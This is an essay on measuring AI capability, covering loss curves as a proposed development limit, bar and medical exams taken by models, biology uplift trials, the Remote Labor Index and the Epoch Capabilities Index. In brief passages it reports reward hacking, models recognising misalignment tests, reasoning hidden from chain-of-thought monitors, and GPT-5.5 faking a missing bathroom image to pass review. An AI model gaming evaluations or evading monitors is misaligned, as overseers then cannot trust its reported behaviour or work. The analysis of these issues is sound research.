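OpenAI's graph contains a counterexample to the idea that loss measures capability. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. But GPT-5.2 has a much longer time horizon, METR's estimate of the length of task a model can complete. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's horizon was therefore about 6 hours, or 90 times GPT-4's. METR's estimates are very noisy for long tasks, but noise cannot account for a gap that large.

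Most of the progress in between came from reasoning training, which takes place after the point at which OpenAI measures loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put numbers on this in December 2026, when he answered Pachocki and published his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. He compared OpenAI's losses with an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, give these figures:

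| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Going from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.028 and raised the index by 10 points, while going from GPT-4o to o3 raised the index by 22 points with almost no change in loss. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The equal losses of GPT-4o and o1 also support the common guess that OpenAI built one on the other.

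Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A good base model will be fairly capable after ordinary further training, but a mediocre one may be much more capable than its loss suggests. This can be reconciled with Pachocki's picture of latent abilities, since o3's skills may all have been latent in its base model. However, the loss did not indicate how much reasoning training would bring out.

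Loss and capability measures also differ in when they show progress speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index built from a coding benchmark that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that developers' recent training had not focused on. The blogger nostalgebraist traces the speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index to OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. OpenAI's loss was almost flat in 2024 and its trend changed only in 2026, so anyone tracking only loss would have missed the first acceleration.

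### Comparing one laboratory with another

Microsoft supplied the first comparison between two companies' models. With OpenAI's permission, it measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's snapshot of code and got a loss of 0.819. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said this loss was in the same range as that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft used the same text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Suleyman called this access to OpenAI's data a special case.

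Without a shared tokenizer, equally good models can have different losses. Suppose one model splits 1,000 bytes of code into 300 tokens and has an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 270. A second model predicts the whole text equally well, so its total is also 270, but its tokenizer produces only 270 longer tokens. Its loss per token is 1.00. Suleyman suggests that laboratories may have to report bits per byte instead, which means dividing the total by the length of the text:

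270 / (1,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.39 bits per byte

for both models.

Measuring loss in bits per byte would remove the effect of the tokenizer but not that of the training data. Pachocki warns that loss on code is a poor guide to the general capabilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. The same caution applies to MAI-2, to a lesser degree. If Microsoft used a larger share of code than OpenAI did, MAI-2 could match GPT-5.6 Sol on this snapshot and still be worse at predicting history books or medical records. Hu and colleagues also found that the relationship between loss and task scores varies between model families, even when loss is measured on the same text.

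Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves. A reader can look for a bend in each curve, but cannot tell which company has the better base model or whether a fall of 0.1 means as much for both companies.

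### Whether the curve could be an artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, thinks this is unlikely but possible, because OpenAI acknowledges holding out only a small amount of data.

A small sample alone is unlikely to produce such a bend. All the models were tested on the same code, so a few unusually hard files would raise every model's loss, and the effect would largely cancel in comparisons between them. An error that affects some models more than others would be more serious, and at least two such errors are possible.

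One is the change of tokenizer that OpenAI made with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.86 in GPT-4's tokens. The tokenizer change would then account for part of the flat stretch after GPT-4, and the later acceleration would be smaller than sevenfold. But it could not explain the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 if all the models since GPT-4o use the same tokenizer.

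The other is leakage: newer models might have trained on code that closely resembles the snapshot, such as later versions of the same files, and would then predict it better without being more capable in general. Outsiders cannot check this because the code is private. Microsoft's model also got well below 0.9, which is mildly reassuring if Microsoft kept OpenAI's code out of its training data. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's unreleased November model also has a much lower loss than its predecessors on different text. It would be a better test than either result if OpenAI published its models' losses on a second, unrelated text.

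### Loss as a limit on development

Several people outside OpenAI support the measure despite these problems. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and base limits on in many schemes for slowing AI development. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure it was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz wants every leading developer to publish its losses, even if those figures at first allow comparisons only between models of the same family.

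Tenobrus's argument gained support when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the threshold in California's law. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress. A better pretraining algorithm lowers the loss even if the FLOP count stays the same.

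Kaplan supports publishing losses but argues that a limit on loss alone would not work. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. It would also give developers a reason to manipulate the measure. For example, a developer facing a limit on code loss could leave much of the code out of pretraining and train the model on it afterwards. Pachocki acknowledges that new methods can blur the boundary between stages of training, which would make a rule against this hard to enforce.

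Kaplan also objects on safety grounds. A cap on pretraining would encourage developers to train smaller base models harder with reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score or pursue the wrong goals. On Anthropic's automated misalignment tests, where lower scores are better, its smallest recent model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, compared with 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with more pretraining therefore behaved better, but Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests, which could lower the scores without any improvement in behaviour. He also concedes part of Pachocki's case, since a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning internally, where a monitor that reads its chain of thought will not see it.

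The two proposals are closer than the dispute suggests, because Pachocki wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's list of other measurements includes a capability index measured after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures for models that outsiders cannot use.

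## Exams designed for people, taken by AI

Loss describes a base model, so finding out what a finished model can do requires giving it tasks. Developers often choose exams written for people, partly because the scores seem easy to interpret. Many people have passed a bar or medical exam and then gone to work, so a pass suggests what a person can do on the job. When a model takes the same exam, people are the source system and the model is the target.

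### Why exam scores predict how well people work

A licensing exam tests a small part of what a job requires. Bar exams don't test whether candidates can open a file, remember last week's meeting or notice that half of a contract is missing, because nearly all of them can.

Suppose a lawyer completes a task if she gets the legal question right and does everything else right, and that people do everything else right 95% of the time, whatever their exam score. Someone who answers 60% of exam questions correctly then completes 57% of tasks, and someone who answers 80% completes 76%. For people, a is 1 and k is 0.95 in the formula C = k · P^a. By that formula, a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly should complete about 86% of tasks. But if the model does everything else right only 30% of the time, it will complete 27%.

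Test designers can check an exam by comparing candidates' scores with their later performance at work. This measures k for people, but it cannot show that k is lower for another kind of test-taker, because everyone in the data has the abilities that the exam doesn't test.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity, a term from psychology, as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question. Construct validity includes content validity, which requires the tasks to cover every important aspect of the ability, and predictive validity, which requires the scores to forecast later performance. A bar exam omits most of what lawyers do, so it has low content validity as a test of lawyering, but it may still predict quite well which people will make good lawyers.

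### When the same score means different abilities

Comparing two groups on one test also requires measurement invariance, meaning that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to:

P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ)

X is the set of answers, θ is the ability and G is the group. The comparability assumption is the converse, that the same score implies the same ability.

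A two-question test meant to measure legal reasoning can show how invariance fails. Question 1 asks for a rule that appears in every textbook, and question 2 asks the candidate to apply that rule to a new case. The model has read all the textbooks, so it nearly always gets question 1 right, regardless of how well it reasons.

| | Person, weak reasoning | Person, strong reasoning | Model, weak reasoning | Model, strong reasoning |
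|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 30% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Question 2 | 20% | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| Expected score out of 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.65 |

A model with weak reasoning gets an average score of 1.15, which in a person would indicate reasoning about two-thirds of the way from weak to strong. The score also separates models less well than it does people, because only question 2 still depends on a model's reasoning.

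Here an analyst could find the problem by scoring each question separately. A person who averages 1.15 would get question 1 right about 63% of the time and question 2 about 53%, while the model gets them right 95% and 20% of the time. But if the new case had also appeared in the training data, the model might get both questions right 95% of the time, and the analyst could not distinguish it from an excellent lawyer by its answers alone.

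### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. Half of the exam's marks are for multiple-choice questions and half are for essays.

The bar exam's administrators do not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for the percentile it reported for GPT-4. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this percentile matched a chart of February results from Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat candidates score much lower than first-time ones. Martínez kept GPT-4's score the same and changed only the comparison group.

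| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. Among those who pass, the share below GPT-4 is therefore

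(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, which is the figure for a score of 300 in Martínez's conversion table. He had to assume that scores follow a normal distribution and infer its spread from New York's pass rate, so these percentiles are approximate. The researchers who originally tested GPT-4 reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

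The score also depended on choices the testers made. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, but found that GPT-4 answered 70.9% of those questions correctly after a bare instruction and 79.5% after a prompt with sample questions and answers. The change of prompt by itself moved GPT-4 from the 48th to the 82nd percentile among people who had passed. The essay score is less certain because the original researchers graded the essays themselves, without the official rubric or the training that bar examiners receive.

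Whichever group of people GPT-4 is compared with, the exam doesn't measure how well an AI would practice law. Martínez points out that GPT-4 had absorbed so much legal text in training that it effectively took a closed-book exam with the book open. Its uneven results fit that explanation. Among those who passed, it ranked above most people on multiple choice and below most on essays. That gap would be unusual in a lawyer, and a single percentile hides it. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, but anyone who converts a newer model's exam score into a percentile still has to choose a reference group.

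### Models that score well and users who do not

A model that can produce the right answer may still fail to help the person asking. Language models score nearly perfectly on medical licensing exams. In 2025, Andrew Bean and other researchers reported a randomised study of how well such models help the public. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what the condition might be and what to do, such as waiting or calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they liked.

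Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models managed less than 34.5% and 44.2%, no better than the control group. The models received the whole description when working alone, but only what the participant typed when helping someone. The models date from 2024, and the participants only imagined having the symptoms.

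Biology has a similar gap, although the models did help there. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices attempted difficult written and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, they also beat the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Yet the models often did better alone than with a novice. Only ten people answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so the results depend heavily on a few individuals.

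### From written biology tests to a laboratory

All of that work took place at a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also helps novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

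The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Four people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.76).

Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. They used it to estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

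The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on the main outcome. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the true rates were much lower. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

The same generation of models had excellent scores on written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, the leading model of early 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, according to Zhang and colleagues. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their results on this test, and Zhang's novices used several of the same models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. AI multiplied accuracy on written tasks by about four in Zhang's study, but success in the laboratory by perhaps 1.4 in Hong's, with a small gap between the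 two intervals. The comparison is loose, since the people and the tasks were different, but high written scores clearly translated into much less laboratory success than one might have assumed.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. But people who used the models more did not succeed more often at cell culture, so lack of effort is a less likely explanation.

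The models in the trial are well over a year old. Beam, a recent model, correctly answered 52% of the text-only questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.1% for human experts, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Neither the trial nor the test can show how much such a model would help a novice today. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because people are also getting better at using AI and developers are connecting models to laboratory equipment.

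### Paid work as the test

Unlike these studies, in which a person worked between the model and the result, the Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects to complete on their own. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority think a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good.

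In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 reached 1.7%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. One kind of failure was delivering an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Nobody tests human designers for this, because a person who can make the video will notice how long it is. The agents lacked some of the "everything else" that people have in common and exams leave out.

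The rate then rose quickly:

| Date of results | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the increase came from better conditions. In the July test, reported in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that criticised its drafts. The organisation does not separate the effect of this support from that of the newer models. But better conditions cannot explain the whole increase. Three models in the July test had similar support, and their rates ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%, although Fable 5 also had three times the budget per project.

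The rise weakens one version of the claim that exam scores mislead, which is that models had learned to pass tests without gaining abilities that matter at work. A sceptic could argue this in 2025, but a year later models do two-fifths of the projects to a professional standard. Their high exam scores therefore look more like an early sign of working ability than an illusion. However, the scores did not show when models would gain that ability. Anyone who used exam results in October 2025 to judge a model's usefulness to a client would have been badly wrong.

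Exam scores can also understate progress. The page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists results on the index next to those on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, which the models answered with the help of tools:

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
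| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |

Fable 5.1 completed 0.27 projects for every exam question it got right. Applying that ratio to its successor, Fable 5.2, gives a forecast of 20% on the index, half of what it achieved. A straight line through Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 gives a closer forecast of 32%, which is still too low. The three Anthropic models rank in the same order on both tests. GPT-6 Astra, from another developer, is more than 8 points behind Fable 5.1 on the exam but 3 points ahead on the projects, although a lead that small on 240 projects could easily be chance. The exam ranks models from one developer fairly well but is much less reliable for comparing developers or judging how large a difference is. Four models are too few to establish this pattern, but it is familiar from scaling laws.

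The Center for AI Safety ran into the same difficulty when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on four older models so that the judge accepted about 3% of projects, roughly the same share as people had. On two newer models, the judge accepted more than twice as many projects as people did, 17.9% versus 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% versus 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was missing from its 3D model, which a judge can catch only by opening the 3D file.

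Agents were also no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. In July, they still could not do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding work in minutes that would take a person hours. Ranking these projects by their difficulty for people would therefore give the wrong order for AI, which is another failure of measurement invariance.

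Even the index covers only some kinds of paid work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and those that take weeks to evaluate. An agent that completed every project in the index could therefore still be worse than people at much of what freelancers do.

### How researchers build benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks are further from real work than this one. Bean and colleagues searched six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly for papers from 2018 to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 benchmarks that met their criteria. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 38% reused material from human exams or other existing sources, and 41% included artificial tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe.

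Reusing a human exam to test AI carries over design choices that made sense only for people. The AIME mathematics competition does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which have been difficult for language models. Strict answer formats can instead understate a model's ability, because it can lose marks for formatting even when its reasoning is correct.

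Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measures what they claim, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Nearly half of the definitions that papers gave for the ability under test were contested, as with "harmlessness". These findings concern how researchers design and describe benchmarks. A badly documented benchmark may still predict useful work, and the reviewers did not test whether better-documented ones predict it more accurately. The reviewers also used some discretion, since pairs of them agreed only moderately on the same papers.

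### Whether anyone knows what the tests should measure

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that better documentation would not be enough, because the field lacks a theory of what AI tests should measure. Psychologists can defend a test of understanding other people's beliefs, for example, because they can explain what the ability is for. Apes and humans evolved in groups where they had to cooperate and compete, so it makes sense that they would have this ability and that different tests of it would give consistent results. Language models have no such history, so if one passes the test, researchers can't use this kind of explanation to show that it has the ability rather than some other way of producing the right answers.

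Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use IQ as their example. Commentators had given GPT-4 an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 an IQ of 100. A person's IQ score is informative because people who do well on one kind of reasoning task tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute to a general factor called g. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite evidence that the models' results did not show this pattern, and conclude that the scores were effectively meaningless even though the models had answered the same questions as people.

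One reply is that models' abilities do vary together, in a pattern of their own, as Ruan and colleagues found. This supports the idea of a general factor for models and is the basis for attempts to merge many benchmarks into one index. But the factor may mostly reflect how much training each model received, and it does not show that a model has the abilities of a person with the same IQ score.

A more practical reply is that a theory can come later, since people built useful thermometers long before physicists understood heat. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also mention thermometers, to make clear that they aren't denying machines are intelligent. Heat existed before anyone could measure it, and machine intelligence may too. They accept that ability ultimately shows itself in reliable success, but object that nobody has said what counts as success for a language model.

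The Remote Labor Index is useful to someone hiring an AI agent because it defines success as work that a client would accept. Counting accepted projects requires no theory of machine intelligence, but such a theory becomes relevant when the client wants to know about work outside the index, such as managing a team. A person who designs good buildings and edits good videos can probably also keep an appointment. To infer the same about a model, the client needs some reason to think that those abilities go together in machines as well.

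## Combining benchmarks into one capability index

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI uses this pattern to summarise 41 benchmarks in one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A benchmark usually lasts one to three years before the best models approach 100%. The index covers a longer period because some models have scores on both older and newer benchmarks, and those scores link the two.

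### How the index puts models on one scale

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, from the pattern of their results. In the version that Epoch AI uses, each benchmark takes the place of a question:

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in index points. σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, and the slope, α, sets how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. A model should score 50% when C equals D.

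The same index value therefore corresponds to different scores on different tests. In Epoch AI's data, one version of GPT-5 mini has an index of 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder test.

Two benchmarks can also be equally difficult but have different slopes. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning code, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4:

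| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an index of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A benchmark whose scores rise steeply with capability is precise over a narrow range. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score gives about seven times as much information as a WeirdML score about a model near 145. For a model 25 points above the benchmarks' difficulty, WeirdML is about three times as informative, because the model would score 88% on it but over 99% on ARC-AGI.

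The simplest form of item response theory gives every question the same slope. A one-point advantage in ability then multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question, just as a given gap in chess ratings implies the same odds of winning at any level of play. AI benchmarks differ too much to share one slope, so Epoch AI estimates a slope for each.

### Two models with one test in common

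Taking logarithms of the odds turns the formula into a straight line:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

Suppose an older model scores 90% on an old test and 27% on a shared test. A newer model scores 73% on the shared test and 50% on a new one. All three tests have a slope of 0.1, and the older model has an index of 130.

For a score of 27%, the left side of the equation is about −1, so the older model is 10 points below the shared test's difficulty, which puts that difficulty at 140. For 73%, the left side is about +1, so the newer model is 10 points above the difficulty, at 150. The same steps give the old test a difficulty of 108 and the new test 150. For the two missing results, the formula predicts that the older model should score about 12% on the new test and the newer model about 99% on the old test.

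The example assumes a value for the slope, which can't be estimated from two scores on one test. If the shared test had a slope of 0.2, the same scores would put the models only 10 points apart, with the newer one at 140. To compare the slopes of two tests, an analyst needs at least two models that took both. Suppose two such models score 50% and 62% on the old test, and 27% and 50% on the shared one. Their log-odds differ by 0.5 on the old test and by 1 on the shared test, so the shared test is twice as steep.

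Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or training compute. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information. It then rescales the capability estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. These values are arbitrary, and Epoch AI may revise them. Those two models have no margin of error by definition, and every other model's margin of error describes its position relative to them.

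### What the newer models' scores depend on

Older models determine much of the scale on which newer ones are measured. If very few models have informative scores on both an old and a new benchmark, an error in linking the two shifts every score that depends on that link. In the example, getting one slope wrong by a factor of two moved the newer model's score by 10 points, and would have moved the score of every later model linked through it. Later results can improve the estimate of a slope, but they cannot replace the informative scores that are missing when models score near the top of the old benchmark and near the bottom of the new one.

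The calibration also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape after shifting and stretching. On a logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% represents about as much capability as going from 73% to 88% or from 88% to 95%. Real benchmarks may not fit this curve. If a fifth of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that scores 73% may have solved 91% of the valid questions. With a slope of 0.1, the standard formula places the model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, but the corrected score would place it 23 points above. Epoch AI has corrected for guessing and for score ceilings like this one in a separate index built from WeirdML, but this requires knowing where the ceilings are.

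Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the index with IQ scores and school tests. He points out that other curve shapes can fit benchmark data about as well as the logistic curve, although changing the shape for all benchmarks together would mostly alter fine details. If each benchmark can have its own shape, however, the data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

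Examiners face a similar problem when they link tests for different school years to measure how much children learn. Depending on the method, older pupils can appear to progress faster or more slowly than younger ones. Examiners may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while the ECI covers about 200 models, most of which have been tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

### The acceleration of 2024

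*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports such an acceleration, with the best score on the index rising 90% faster from April 2024 than before. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% from October 2024.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested this more carefully with four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and the WeirdML index. The researchers tried eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. They fitted each curve to only the early data, measured how well it predicted later results, then added one more observation and repeated the test. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction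 error over the following six months.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted nearly as well, so the study is evidence that progress accelerated, but it doesn't establish by how much. The conclusion held whether the researchers used only record-breaking models or all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

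A single straight line fitted WeirdML best, possibly because the benchmark strictly limits attempts and tools. However, it also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is little data for detecting a change.

### Whether the tests changed instead

Another explanation, from Lewis, is that the index may have started to measure a different mix of skills just as the models changed. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and from 2024 they produced many new ones on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models.

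Changing the tests in an index could make it accelerate, as an invented example shows. Before 2024, models gain 8 points a year in both knowledge and reasoning. Afterwards they gain 4 in knowledge and 12 in reasoning. A fixed set of tests that weights the two skills equally shows a steady gain of 8 points a year. If tests of reasoning alone replace the old ones, the index speeds up from 8 points a year to 12. Someone who wants AI for mathematics would call that acceleration real, but someone who cares equally about both skills would not.

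Lewis has three pieces of evidence:

- Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The difference grows to about two if the fit leaves out a penalty that pulls the slopes towards a common value.
- WeirdML, which shows no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope. Its set of tests did not change.
- METR's time horizons also combine older, easier tasks with newer, harder ones that seem to separate models more sharply. Progress sped up at about the point where models moved from one set to the other.

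The last point matters because Epoch AI treats the time horizons as separate evidence. If both measures switched to reasoning tests at about the same time, their agreement is weaker evidence. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different irregularity in METR's tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so later models' horizons could rise through much of this range with little improvement in capability. But this would explain only a temporary acceleration, since the relation between task length and difficulty is close to linear beyond 30 minutes.

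Steeper slopes distort the index only when the fit underestimates them, because the formula otherwise accounts for them. If newer benchmarks are twice as steep as older ones but the fit estimates 1.5 times, it overstates gains on the newer ones by a third. Correcting for this would reduce a 90% acceleration to about 43%. This is only a rough guide to how much of the acceleration the penalty could explain, because slopes estimated without the penalty are noisier.

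The timing for individual companies also counts against a purely statistical explanation. As nostalgebraist found, OpenAI's models began improving faster well before Anthropic's did. Underestimated slopes should have affected both companies once their models took the same tests. A change in the mix of skills could still fit this pattern, since OpenAI developed reasoning models early. Lewis calls his own case far from conclusive.

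Epoch AI says the index is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is, so a steeper trend means faster progress. It accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. According to the April study, the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily use reinforcement learning, so progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

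The two sides therefore mostly agree that models began to improve faster on the kind of test that became common in 2024. Checking the broader claim would require a varied set of tasks, unchanged since before 2024, on which old models don't score near zero and new models don't score near 100%, and few existing benchmarks cover that range of difficulty.

### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic has published its own version of the index, the AECI, in its model reports since Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, which also converts the scores into time horizons. The AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. Few results connect these benchmarks with Epoch AI's public data, so a score of 150 on one index may not mean the same as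 150 on the other.

Anthropic can write harder internal benchmarks before its models saturate the public ones, but using them also gives the company more influence over the result. If it trains its models for the skills its own benchmarks test, the models' scores will rise faster on the AECI than on an index built by outsiders.

The same scores can lead to different conclusions depending on the choice of trend. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, contrasted an outside view that Mythos was on trend with an Anthropic chart on which it appeared to make six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader replied that both conclusions came from the same AECI scores.

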